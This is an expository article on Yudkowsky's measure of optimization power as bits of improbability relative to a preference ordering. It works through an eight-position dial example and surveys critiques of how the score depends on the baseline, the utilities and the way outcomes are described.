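# Measuring optimization power as entropy reduction relative to a preference ordering

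## The question and the concepts it needs

Optimization power measures how strongly a system pushes the world towards the outcomes that rank highest by the system's own standard. Its unit is the bit, which is also used for information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed the measure in a series of blog posts in 2008. Others have since found faults in it and developed other measures.

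The measure is meant to compare how strongly different processes optimize. A chess program steers games towards won positions, and natural selection steers populations towards genes that copy themselves efficiently. It seems fair to ask which steers more strongly, but won games and surviving genes have no common unit. Yudkowsky proposed asking how rarely a result that good would occur if nothing were steering towards it. If random moves would win the game once in a million tries, and random shuffling of genes would produce an equally fit organism once in a million tries, the two results get the same score.

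### Where the idea came from

An informal description of optimization power came before the numerical measure. In June 2008, Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* described a mind's power as "your ability to hit small targets in a large search space". Hitting a target among possible futures is planning, and hitting one among possible designs is invention. Vehicles are such a small target that randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce one, or even a wheeled cart. Yudkowsky counted both natural selection and human thought as optimizers, but granted that neither has consistent preferences, so the label is approximate for both.

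In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quoted the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. He thought this definition was about as close as one could get to his own notion without measuring in bits.

*Optimization* (September 2008) introduced bits as the unit of optimization power. On this account, an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that takes up about one millionth of the space of possibilities, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Three more posts followed on successive days at the end of October. *Aiming at the Target* (2008) set out what a preference is, and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) stated the measure most fully. The third, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, distinguished optimization power from intelligence.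 According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, to talk about intelligence one has to divide the power by the resources used, or by the optimization that had already gone into building the system.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded within a day that the division was "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter. The undivided score leaves out resources entirely. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if time and the number of trials don't count, the best algorithm is usually to try every possibility in turn.

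Yudkowsky wanted a definition that did not use human abilities as the standard. He compared the IQ test to a test of "flight quality" standardized on pigeons, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers. He also wanted to compare minds with different goals, and to recognize a mind by watching it, without knowing its goals in advance. He offered the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate, because nobody can calculate it outside small formal problems.

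### A dial with eight positions

We can define the terms using a dial with eight positions, X0 to X7. Left alone, the dial settles at random, with each position equally likely. A machine beside it can interfere with the dial.

The *outcome space* is the set of results that a description treats as possible and distinct. Here it has eight members. It depends on the description as well as the dial, because someone with a magnifying glass could distinguish a thousand positions.

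A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. It allows ties and does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. For the dial, the outcomes are ranked by index from X0, the worst, to X7, the best. *Aiming at the Target* writes an ordering with ties as A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where ~ marks indifference, and pictures it as an archery target with the best outcomes at the centre and equally good ones in the same ring. Chess has an enormous number of final positions but only three rings (win, draw and loss). An ordering may not contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles can occur among competing variants of a gene, and *Optimization* holds that one cannot interpret the resulting churning as optimization at all.

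A *utility function* contains more information than a preference ordering. It assigns numbers to outcomes, and those numbers also determine how gambles rank. If the machine's utility for each position is its index, X4 has a utility of 4, while a fair coin flip between X0 and X7 has an average utility of 3.5, so getting X4 for certain is better. If the utility instead doubles at each step, from 1 for X0 to 128 for X7, X4 has a utility of 16 and the coin flip averages 64.5, so the coin flip is better. The ordering of the eight positions is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which option is better.

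The numbers are partly arbitrary. If we multiply the first machine's utilities by 3 and add 5, the comparison becomes 17 against 15.5, but the machine still makes the same choice between these and any other gambles. The ratios between differences in utility also stay the same. In the first machine's utilities, the step from X0 to X4 is 4/7 of the step from X0 to X7, before and after the rescaling. One could check this fraction by experiment, because the machine is indifferent between getting X4 for certain and a gamble that gives X7 with probability 4/7 and X0 otherwise. For the second machine the fraction is 15/127, so it would give up X4 for a much smaller chance of X7.

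This old result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern limits how optimization can be measured. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) treat any definition as "very questionable" if its value changes when someone adds a constant to the utilities or multiplies them by a positive number. Yudkowsky had used the same fact in 2008 to reject the most obvious measure, the average utility that a system achieves. Average utility can compare a system's performance on different days if its utility function stays fixed, but it can't compare systems with different goals, because each system's utilities have their own scale.

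The *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes that we assume would hold if the system were not optimizing. For the dial, it gives each position a probability of 1/8. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it the default distribution and interpret it as one's beliefs about what happens if the system does nothing or takes some default action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the machine has two actions, spinning the dial again and leaving it alone. One policy is to spin whenever the dial shows X3 or lower and otherwise leave it. If the machine can spin as often as it likes, the dial ends up in the upper half, with probability 1/4 for each of X4, X5, X6 and X7. If it can spin only once, each upper position has probability 3/16 and each lower one 1/16. Another policy is to toss a coin and spin on heads, whatever the dial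 shows. This policy spins the dial as often as the single-spin version of the first, but every position keeps its baseline probability of 1/8.

### Surprise, entropy and their relatives

The *surprise* of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory* that learning a fact that eliminates half of the remaining probability provides one bit. Learning that the undisturbed dial has landed on X6 or X7, an event with probability 1/4, therefore provides 2 bits, and learning that it has landed on X7 provides 3.

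Claude Shannon (1948) gave mostly practical reasons for using a logarithm in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. For example, adding a two-position relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states but raises the base-2 logarithm by one, which matches how engineers already counted relays. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) lists the properties that single out the logarithm: rarer events carry more information, small changes in probability make small changes in information, and the information from independent events adds. If two independent dials each have a 1/4 chance of landing on X6 or better, the chance that both do is 1/16, which is worth 4 bits, 2 for each dial. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Many papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.

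*Shannon entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution:

H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

For the undisturbed dial, the sum has eight terms of 1/8 × 3, so the entropy is 3 bits. This is the maximum for eight outcomes, because entropy is greatest when the outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. The machine that spins until it reaches the upper half reduces the entropy to 2 bits. If it can spin again only once, the entropy falls only to 2.81 bits.

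Optimizing means more than lowering entropy. A dial that always stops at X7 has zero entropy, but so does a dial that always stops at X0, the worst position. A measure of optimization must therefore also use the preference ranking. *Measuring Optimization Power* does this by taking the surprise of one event, doing at least this well under the baseline, and calls the result the negentropy (negative entropy) of the system "relative to a preference ordering".

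Yudkowsky illustrates this with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and whose position is unknown. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. Under the second law of thermodynamics, one bit of entropy must then go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but entropy relative to people's preferences has, because they care about the switch and not about the photon. If they cared about every particle equally, the second law would prevent this reduction.

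*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes. In the notation of *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023), P is the actual distribution and Q the model:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose Q is the baseline distribution and P is the distribution of the dial under the machine that spins until it reaches the upper half. The probability of each upper position doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, so the logarithm in each of their terms is 1 and the divergence is 1 bit. With one spin, it is 0.19 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as they are for the machine that tosses a coin. The order of the arguments matters. Exchanging P and Q in the first case makes the divergence infinite, because P gives X0 zero probability. Like entropy, KL divergence does not depend on the ranking, so a machine that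 spins until the dial shows X3 or lower also has a divergence of 1 bit.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Connect a lamp to the undisturbed dial so that it lights at X4 and above. Before looking at the lamp, an observer has 3 bits of uncertainty about the dial, and afterwards 2, so the lamp carries 1 bit about the dial. A lamp that flickers at random carries none. The quantity is symmetric, so the dial tells the observer exactly as much about the lamp. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) also writes it as a KL divergence, from the distribution the two variables would have if they were independent to the one they really have.

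*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between an input and an output, over all ways of choosing the input. For example, the machine might have two buttons, one that sends the dial to a random position in the upper half and one that does the same for the lower half. If the machine always presses the first button, the mutual information between the button and the dial is 0 bits. If it presses the first button three times in four, the mutual information is 0.81 bits, and if it presses both equally often, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which is the capacity. The capacity depends on the buttons and the dial, not on how often the machine presses each button. Real channels often carry less than their capacity. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) gives the example of a noisy signal of fear that carries 0.358 bits per message but has a capacity of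 0.531 bits.

### The comparison with Shannon

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel open their review by asking whether optimization could become measurable in the way information did after Shannon. The hope that it could motivates much of this work. Before Shannon, information was a vague idea. Afterwards, it had several standard measures, each with a clear practical interpretation, and a single scale that applied to both telegrams and photographs.

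Entropy became accepted as a measure because people already wanted to know how short a message can be, and entropy gives the limit. Pinkard and Waller illustrate this with four colours that have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, and a code that writes the colours as 1, 01, 001 and 000 uses 1.75 binary digits per colour on average. No lossless code has a shorter average. Yudkowsky's posts define and interpret optimization power, but they don't meet that standard because they contain no comparable theorem.

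A theory of optimization also differs from Shannon's theory in subject matter. Shannon left meaning out because all that matters to the engineer is that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. A theory of optimization has to put some meaning back, because it must specify which outcomes are better. It also needs a baseline, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter argued that bits of optimization therefore measure a gap between the world and a counterfactual, while Shannon's bits measure the resolution of uncertainty. Another commenter saw no difference, arguing that resolving uncertainty is the same as ruling out counterfactuals.

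### Two tests for a measure

Whatever its theoretical merits, a score like this is useful only if people know what a high value means. Two tests help people interpret it.

One question is whether a high score shows that a system is an agent, meaning that it picks its actions for what it expects them to bring about. A lead weight fixed at the right spot inside the dial will make it stop at X7 every time, and a machine with a camera and a motor could do no better. Readers raised the problem as soon as the October posts appeared. Yudkowsky had written that stars are not optimization processes, and one reader replied that they are, since they maximize the production of entropy. Someone answered in the same thread that picking one gas cloud out of a million takes at most 20 bits, far less than natural selection accumulates. That answer makes a star a weak optimizer but doesn't define what kind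 of thing an optimizer is.

The other test is whether the score stays the same when only the description changes. Someone might record the dial's four lowest positions as a single outcome, "low", which reduces the eight outcomes to five. Treating several detailed states as one is called *coarse-graining*. Someone else may record the machine's utilities on a different scale. Neither change affects the dial or the machine. If the score changes anyway, it partly measures the description, and two people who describe the same machine differently will disagree about how powerful it is.

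A measure can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a score might stay the same under every redescription but be equally high for the lead weight and the machine with the camera.

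## Calculating optimization power from a ranking and a baseline

Yudkowsky's calculation starts from a result that has already occurred. Suppose the machine beside the dial leaves it at X6. Two of the eight positions, X6 and X7, rank at least that high, and the undisturbed dial would have stopped at one of them with probability 1/4. Since −log₂(1/4) = 2, the machine's optimization power is 2 bits.

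In general, if x is the outcome achieved and Q is the baseline,

OP(x) = −log₂ Q(outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

For the dial, this gives the following scores:

| Final position | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at least as good | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score in bits | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.42 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are unevenly spaced. Improving the result from X0 to X4 adds 1 bit, and so does improving it from X6 to X7, because each further bit halves the baseline probability of doing at least as well. Ties can lower a score. If the machine ranks X7 first, X6 second, and the other six positions tied for last, X7 and X6 keep their 3 and 2 bits. The other six all score 0, because every position is at least as good as they are.

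Because the formula counts the better positions along with the achieved one, it also works when outcomes vary continuously. Imagine a pointer that can stop anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with no part of the scale more likely than any other and higher readings better. Any exact reading has probability zero, but the pointer stops at 0.9 or above with probability 0.1, which is worth 3.32 bits. A reading of 0.99 is worth 6.64 bits. Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, wrote the probability of an equal or better outcome as an integral. With q as the baseline's probability density, the score becomes

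OP(x) = −log₂ ∫ q(y) dy, taken over all y ranked at least as high as x

The dial's scores stop at 3 bits, but the pointer's have no upper limit.

### Difficulty and value

AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong did not think anyone should fear such an AI.

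A reader replied that the problem, not the AI, is to blame in such a case. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the highest possible value, the first bit of optimization secures that much, and another hundred bits can't add much more. The reply is correct, but it relies on knowing the solutions' values, which the ranking doesn't include.

Altair illustrated the same loss with two optimizers that reach outcomes of equal utility. Their baselines match except at the top, where the second has a longer tail of much better outcomes. The total probability of doing better is the same for both, so their scores are equal, even though the second optimizer fell much further short of the best possible outcomes. If the second baseline instead has a longer tail at the bottom, the second optimizer seems more impressive because it avoided worse disasters, but the scores are still equal.

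### Independent problems

Scores from independent problems can be added. Suppose the machine sets two independent dials, the first to X6 and the second to X7. The baseline probabilities of doing at least as well are 1/4 and 1/8, so the probability of doing at least as well on both is 1/32. The combined score is therefore 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the first dial and 3 for the second.

This calculation uses a separate ranking for each dial. If the machine has a single ranking of pairs of positions, a better result on one dial may make up for a worse result on the other, and the separate scores then don't add up to the joint score. Suppose it ranks pairs by the sum of their indices. X7 on the first dial and X6 on the second is then as good as X6 and X7, and two X7s are better. Three of the 64 pairs therefore do at least as well as the one achieved, so the joint score is 4.42 bits, while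 the separate scores add up to 5. If both dials stop at X4, the separate scores add up to 2 bits, but 28 of the 64 pairs have indices that sum to 8 or more, so the joint score is only 1.19 bits.

No other ranking of pairs fixes this if two X7s still rank highest. The lower-ranked of X6-and-X7 and X7-and-X6, or either one if they tie, has at least three pairs at or above it, counting itself, so it can't reach 5 bits.

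Adding scores also rewards repetition. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight states. It scores 3 bits on the first attempt and has a total of 6 after the second, although it is no stronger than before. The reader suggested calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score on a single attempt. Using the expected score also prevents one unlucky attempt from understating a robot's ability.

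### Averaging over what an action produces

To score an action with uncertain results, we can average the scores of its possible outcomes:

OP(a) = Σ P_a(x) · OP(x)

where P_a is the distribution of outcomes that action a produces. The machine that spins the dial until it reaches the upper half has an equal chance of scoring 1, 1.42, 2 or 3 bits, so it averages 1.85. If it may spin only once, it averages 1.47.

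These numbers look less impressive next to the undisturbed dial's average of 1.09 bits, which is the total of the eight scores in the table (8.70) divided by eight. The single-spin machine averages only 0.38 bits more. A machine that spins until the dial reaches the *lower* half still averages 0.32 bits, even though its results are worse than the undisturbed dial's by this ranking.

The average is higher for continuous outcomes. Before the pointer stops, the baseline probability of doing at least as well as its eventual reading is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that this value is below 1/2 is 1/2, the probability that it is below 1/4 is 1/4, and so on. The score therefore exceeds s bits with probability 2^(−s), and the average is

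∫₀^∞ 2^(−s) ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

The shape of the baseline makes no difference to this result, as long as there are no ties.

The baseline averages more than zero because the worst outcome scores 0 and every other outcome scores more. Subtracting this average would make the undisturbed dial score zero on average, but the amount to subtract depends on the ranking. When the ranking distinguishes only X7 and X6 and ties all other outcomes for last, the undisturbed dial averages 0.63 bits instead of 1.09.

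Luck also matters when someone uses the score to detect an optimizer. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats a highly optimized event as strong evidence that something is optimizing. A reader objected that this repeats a known mistake with p-values, which also measure the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence *against* an optimizer, even though the baseline gives only a 1 in 1,024 chance of a result at least that good.

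The objection is sound. Updating correctly requires comparing the probability of the exact result with and without an optimizer. If the machine always produces X7 when switched on, finding the dial at X6 proves that the machine was off, even though X6 scores 2 bits.

### Whether the score is an entropy

Yudkowsky calls the score negentropy relative to a preference ordering, and the name fits the definition of negentropy in Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022). Physicists call a fully detailed state a microstate and a set of such states a macrostate. Altair defines the negentropy of a macrostate as the number of times one has to halve the whole space of possibilities to reach it. If the dial stops at X6, the relevant macrostate is "X6 or better". It contains two of the eight positions, so reaching it takes two halvings, and its negentropy is 2 bits, the same as the score.

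This macrostate includes X7, which did not happen. The dial actually rests at one known position, so it has no entropy left. By that measure, the machine has removed 3 bits, but it would also have removed 3 bits by forcing X0, which scores 0.

In Yudkowsky's example, forcing a switch to "saved" scores 1 bit and forcing it to "destroyed" scores 0, although either would release the same photon of waste heat.

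In a small model, the photon has two possible states, A and B, and starts in A. The switch is equally likely to start in either position. The operation always leaves the switch at "saved". It leaves the photon in A if the switch was already at "saved", and puts it in B otherwise. Two combinations of switch and photon are equally likely both before and after the operation, so the total entropy stays at 1 bit. People who care only about the switch are indifferent between the two final combinations, and each combination scores 1 bit of optimization power. Doing nothing would have scored half a bit on average.

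Now suppose people care about keeping the photon in A exactly as much as they care about the switch. "Saved" with A is still the best combination and scores 1 bit. "Saved" with B ties with "destroyed" with A, so it scores 0, because every outcome possible without the operation is at least as good. The operation produces each "saved" combination half the time, so it averages half a bit, the same as doing nothing.

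### Tail improbability, entropy drop and KL divergence

We can call Yudkowsky's quantity tail improbability, since statisticians call the end of a distribution its tail. It is easy to confuse with the fall in Shannon entropy and with the KL divergence from the baseline. On the dial, the entropy drop and the KL divergence are equal because the baseline makes all positions equally likely. They can differ when the baseline is uneven. Suppose the switch, left alone, would end at "saved" with probability 1/8, so its baseline entropy is 0.54 bits.

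| What the system does | Average score | Drop in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Forces the dial to X7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forces the dial to X0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Spins until the upper half | 1.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the uneven switch alone | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Forces it to "saved" | 3 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Forces it to "destroyed" | 0 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Makes both positions equally likely | 1.50 | −0.46 | 0.60 |

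In the last row, the system makes the switch harder to predict, which raises the switch's entropy, but the average score quadruples. Optimization in Yudkowsky's sense can therefore increase Shannon entropy. This happens whenever a bad outcome is almost certain without the system and the system creates a real chance of a good one.

KL divergence equals OP(x) in the special case where a system restricts the result to outcomes at least as good as x and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This is because each remaining probability is divided by the baseline probability of the set. The machine that spins until it lands in the upper half works this way. Its divergence is 1 bit, which is the score of X4, the worst position it can stop on. Its average score is 0.85 bits higher because it usually does better than X4 by luck.

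### Armstrong's argument about mixtures

In June 2012, Armstrong asked whether the score behaves like an entropy when the result is uncertain. Suppose the system is equally likely to produce X7 or X4. The entropy of an even mix of two cases that don't overlap is the average of their entropies plus the uncertainty about which case holds. The scores of X7 and X4 average 2 bits, and a fair coin flip adds 1, for a total of 3, which is the score of X7 alone. But an even chance of the best outcome or a worse one can't be as good as the best outcome for certain, so the score doesn't follow this rule.

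Treating the score as a *neg*entropy also gives the wrong result. This subtracts the uncertainty from the total and leaves 1 bit, the same score as X4, even though a gamble that gives X4 at worst and X7 half the time is clearly better than X4 for certain.

The remaining candidate, a plain average, gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as X6. Armstrong changed the utilities without changing the ranking to show that this fails too. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes far better than the gamble. X7, X6 and X4 keep their scores of 3, 2 and 1 throughout, so no formula that uses only those scores can rank the gamble correctly in both cases.

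Armstrong also tried treating every possible gamble over the eight positions as an outcome, with all of them equally likely. Getting X7 for certain is then one point among infinitely many, so it has probability zero and an infinite score. If a gamble is scored by averaging the scores of its possible results, one that gives X7 once in 10^1000 tries and X0 otherwise also gets an infinite score, although nearly every other gamble is better. Armstrong concluded that one has to fix the set of outcomes at the start, including any gambles the system might produce. He found this uncomfortable, because for a Bayesian a gamble expresses uncertainty about which outcome will occur and shouldn't count as an extra outcome.

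### When averaging prefers the worse gamble

A ranking can settle some comparisons between gambles. The coin flip between X7 and X4 is better than getting X4 for certain under any utilities that fit the ranking, and it also has the better average score. But a ranking may not settle the comparison when either option could turn out better than the other.

A fair coin flip between X7 and X0 scores 1.5 bits on average, while getting X5 for certain scores 1.42. If the machine's utility for a position equals its index, the flip has an expected utility of 3.5 and X5 has a utility of 5, so the average score favours the option with lower expected utility. If utility instead starts at 1 for X0 and doubles at each step, the flip has an expected utility of 64.5 and X5 has a utility of only 32, so the average score happens to rank the two options correctly.

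Averaging bits amounts to using them as utilities. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, similarly argues that once someone turns ranks into bits and adds up their expected values, finding the best optimizer is the same as maximizing a reward. On the dial, that reward rises most steeply near the top, so the average score favours risk. This happens whatever the machine's own attitude to risk, because the bits are calculated from how the dial behaves when undisturbed.

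*Optimization* says that to judge a mind on uncertain results, one has to know or infer its utility function. One then scores the mind's decision by calculating what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as that of the plan it chose. Yudkowsky never meant the ranking formula, which scores results, to settle choices between plans with uncertain results.

Suppose the machine can choose among four plans: leave the dial alone, flip between X7 and X0, hold the dial at X5, or spin until it reaches the upper half. If utility equals the index, their expected utilities are 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 5.5. Holding at X5 is one of the two best of the four plans, so it scores 1 bit, while the flip scores 0. With the doubling utilities, the expected utilities are 31.9, 64.5, 32 and 60, so the flip becomes the best plan and scores 2 bits, which now matches the machine's preferences.

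However, it requires someone to list the plans and weight each one, so the baseline now covers plans as well as outcomes. The observer's probabilities also have to be right. *Optimization* warns that an observer will underrate a mind that predicts the world better than the observer does. The observer could notice this if the mind kept getting higher utility than the observer expected from its plans.

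Some researchers prefer to define optimization by an ordering alone. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated page from the research group Dovetail, argues that a definition with fewer assumptions yields theorems that apply to more systems. An ordering can show whether a system's state is rising or falling over time, even if the system has no goals, like a ball rolling downhill. The page acknowledges that comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually requires a probability measure or a utility function as well.

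*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* doubts that such a bare definition is much use, since nearly every realistic environment is uncertain. It also considers how to use only a ranking for the related problem of summarizing a run that passes through many states. Two systems can be compared by the best states they reach, the worst, or those at some percentile in between. In the dial example, the flip between X7 and X0 ranks above a guaranteed X5 if we compare best results, but below it if we compare worst results. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

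## How the score depends on the baseline and on the description of outcomes

The dial had a marked list of outcomes and an agreed baseline, which most systems lack. For a company or an organism, someone has to choose both, and the score can change with those choices.

Changing the utilities does not affect the scores if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. For example, when Armstrong raised the utility of X7 to ten trillion, every score stayed the same.

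Splitting an outcome into finer ones also leaves the score unchanged, provided the new outcomes keep the old one's rank and their baseline probabilities add up to its probability. Suppose there are eight scratches beside X0, and someone starts recording which of them the pointer touches. X0 becomes eight outcomes tied for last place, each with a baseline probability of 1/64 if the pointer touches each scratch equally often. The probability of X6 or better is still 1/4, so X6 still scores 2 bits.

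Coarse-graining is riskier because it can erase distinctions in the ranking. Recording X0 to X3 as "low", with probability 1/2, doesn't change the score for X6. Recording X5 and X6 as a single outcome lowers the score for X6 to 1.42 bits, because three positions now count as at least that good. Merging neighbours in the ranking can lower a score but never raise it. If someone merges X0 and X7 into "end of the scale", the ranking doesn't determine where the new outcome belongs.

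### Counting states

For a finite set of outcomes, *Measuring Optimization Power* allows a baseline based on counting, which makes every listed outcome equally likely. Changing the list therefore changes the baseline. If we count the eight scratches as separate outcomes, there are 15 outcomes, and X6 scores log₂(15/2) = 2.91 bits. If we instead split X7 into eight outcomes, nine of the 15 are at least as good as X6, and its score falls to 0.74 bits.

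| Outcomes counted equally | Score for X6 | Score for X7 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight positions | 2 | 3 |
| X0 split into eight | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| X7 split into eight | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The dial and the machine are the same in every row. Splitting X0 into a thousand variants would raise X6's score to 8.98 bits, and splitting it further would raise the score without limit. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example, a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. Under that list, anything that leaves the laws of physics intact would be scored as a very powerful optimizer.

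A longer list of possible outcomes can inflate the score even when every outcome is a real possibility. Armstrong, following a point by the commenter Tim Tyler, imagined a system that has to print a whole number, prefers smaller ones, and always prints 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, there are 10^10 possible numbers and the system scores about 33 bits. With twenty digits, it scores about 66. The higher score correctly reflects that random digits would produce 0 far less often on the second printer, but the system does the same thing in both cases and its task is no harder.

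Counting outcomes doesn't work when the list of possible outcomes is infinite. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of looking for the shortest program that performs some task, where the candidates are all possible programs. Or suppose a system picks the number one million from a list of whole numbers starting at 1. As the list gets longer, the system's score approaches zero if larger numbers are better, and grows without limit if smaller numbers are better. In the second case, the score is about 20 bits when the list contains a trillion numbers.

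### Physical measures

When outcomes are continuous, we need a measure in place of a count, and the obvious measure depends on which quantity we use to describe them. Suppose a workshop cuts cubes with sides of up to one metre, larger cubes are better, and it produces one with a side of 0.9 metres. If every side length is equally likely under the baseline, the probability of a cube at least that large is 0.1, which gives 3.32 bits. We could just as well describe the cube by its volume, which is 0.729 cubic metres. If every volume up to 1 cubic metre is equally likely, the probability is 0.271 and the score is 1.88 bits. If every face area up to 1 square metre is equally likely, the score is 2.40 bits.

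Converting the first baseline correctly from lengths to volumes leaves the score unchanged. Small volumes become more likely than large ones, but the probability of 0.729 or more stays at 0.1, so the score stays at 3.32. The score changes only if someone spreads the probability evenly again over volume. Which quantity really varies evenly depends on the saws and workshops that produce the cubes, and can't be worked out from the geometry of cubes.

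Entropy has the same difficulty, as a coauthor noted in the comments on *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022). The usual extension of Shannon entropy to continuous quantities can be negative, and it changes with the coordinates. For cubes with side lengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, it is 0 bits if we describe the cubes by side length and −1.30 bits if we describe them by volume. KL divergence avoids this because both distributions change together, but it requires a second distribution, so someone still has to choose the baseline.

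The standard measure in statistical mechanics is less arbitrary. It is volume in the space of all particle positions and momenta, which stays constant as an isolated system evolves. But under this measure, heat dominates the score, as a reader of Armstrong's 2012 post noticed. Freezing a gram of water lowers its entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, or roughly 10^23 bits. If a freezer is treated as preferring ice and all microstates are equally likely under the baseline, it scores roughly that much for freezing the gram. Picking one text of a million letters from all the strings of that length scores only 4.7 million bits.

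A physical measure also leaves open how much the baseline should assume about the system. Altair considered a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. The baseline could make every location in the region around the two planets equally likely. It could also cover only the outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel, or only the orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Each restriction builds more knowledge of the rocket into the baseline, so a safe return is more probable under it and scores fewer bits.

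### Random action

Another baseline leaves the system in place but has it act at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does this in a model of an agent with a flawed goal. It starts from a uniform distribution over policies and treats "optimization pressure" as the parameter that controls how far the agent can move from that distribution.

This baseline corrects an odd result of counting. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the score is counted against all possible worlds, pressing the first button gets an enormous score, even though both buttons are equally easy to press. If the baseline is random pressing, the best world has a probability of 1/2, so pressing its button scores 1 bit.

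But the score now depends on how we list the actions. Suppose the machine beside the dial has two actions, setting the dial to X7 and spinning it. Choosing between them at random gives X7 with probability 9/16, so reaching X7 scores 0.83 bits. If we list eight strengths of spin as separate actions, all with the same random result, the probability falls to 2/9 and the score rises to 2.17 bits. A commenter on researcher Abram Demski's post *Meaning and Agency* (2023) made a related point about a child who struggles to pick something up. An adult would probably do worse than the child if they had to choose every joint angle or the timing of every nerve signal. Random choices at that level would almost never lift the object, so even a clumsy grasp would get a high score.

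Other measures also depend on how the system is described. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices compared with uniform random choice, and the score depends on which variables count as choices. Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it later senses, so it depends on which sensors count.

### The world without the system

The most natural baseline may be what would have happened without the system. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant applied this baseline to a robot that tidies a room. The robot's owner thinks the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it.

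*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a version in which the baseline is what would happen if a reference agent, such as one that always does nothing, took the system's place. This baseline changes over time, so someone has to choose when to measure. If the owner always tidies on Sundays, a robot that tidies the room on Monday scores 11 bits that evening and close to zero the following Sunday night.

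Armstrong noticed that outcomes are states of the whole world, including the system itself, so the dial at X6 with the machine beside it is a different state from the dial at X6 with no machine. The baseline covers only worlds without the machine, but the result we want to score is a world with it. To compare them, we have to decide which worlds match apart from the machine. If the machine always produces X6, we then have to match X0 without the machine to X0 with the machine, a world that can't occur.

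Armstrong concluded that the measure needs some coarse-graining that ignores the system. This is easy for the dial, because we can look only at the dial. Such a coarse-graining fails when the ranking concerns the system itself. If a robot ranks every world that contains it above every world that doesn't, all the worlds it prefers have a baseline probability of zero, so it gets an infinite score just by existing.

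Demski objected that the observer's beliefs may not contain the baseline. Yudkowsky had described being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one sequence of turns gets there on time, random driving has a 1 in 59,049 chance of succeeding and the friend scores 15.8 bits. Yudkowsky's actual beliefs don't contain this baseline. He believes that the friend is heading for the airport and knows the way, so he is nearly certain that they will arrive.

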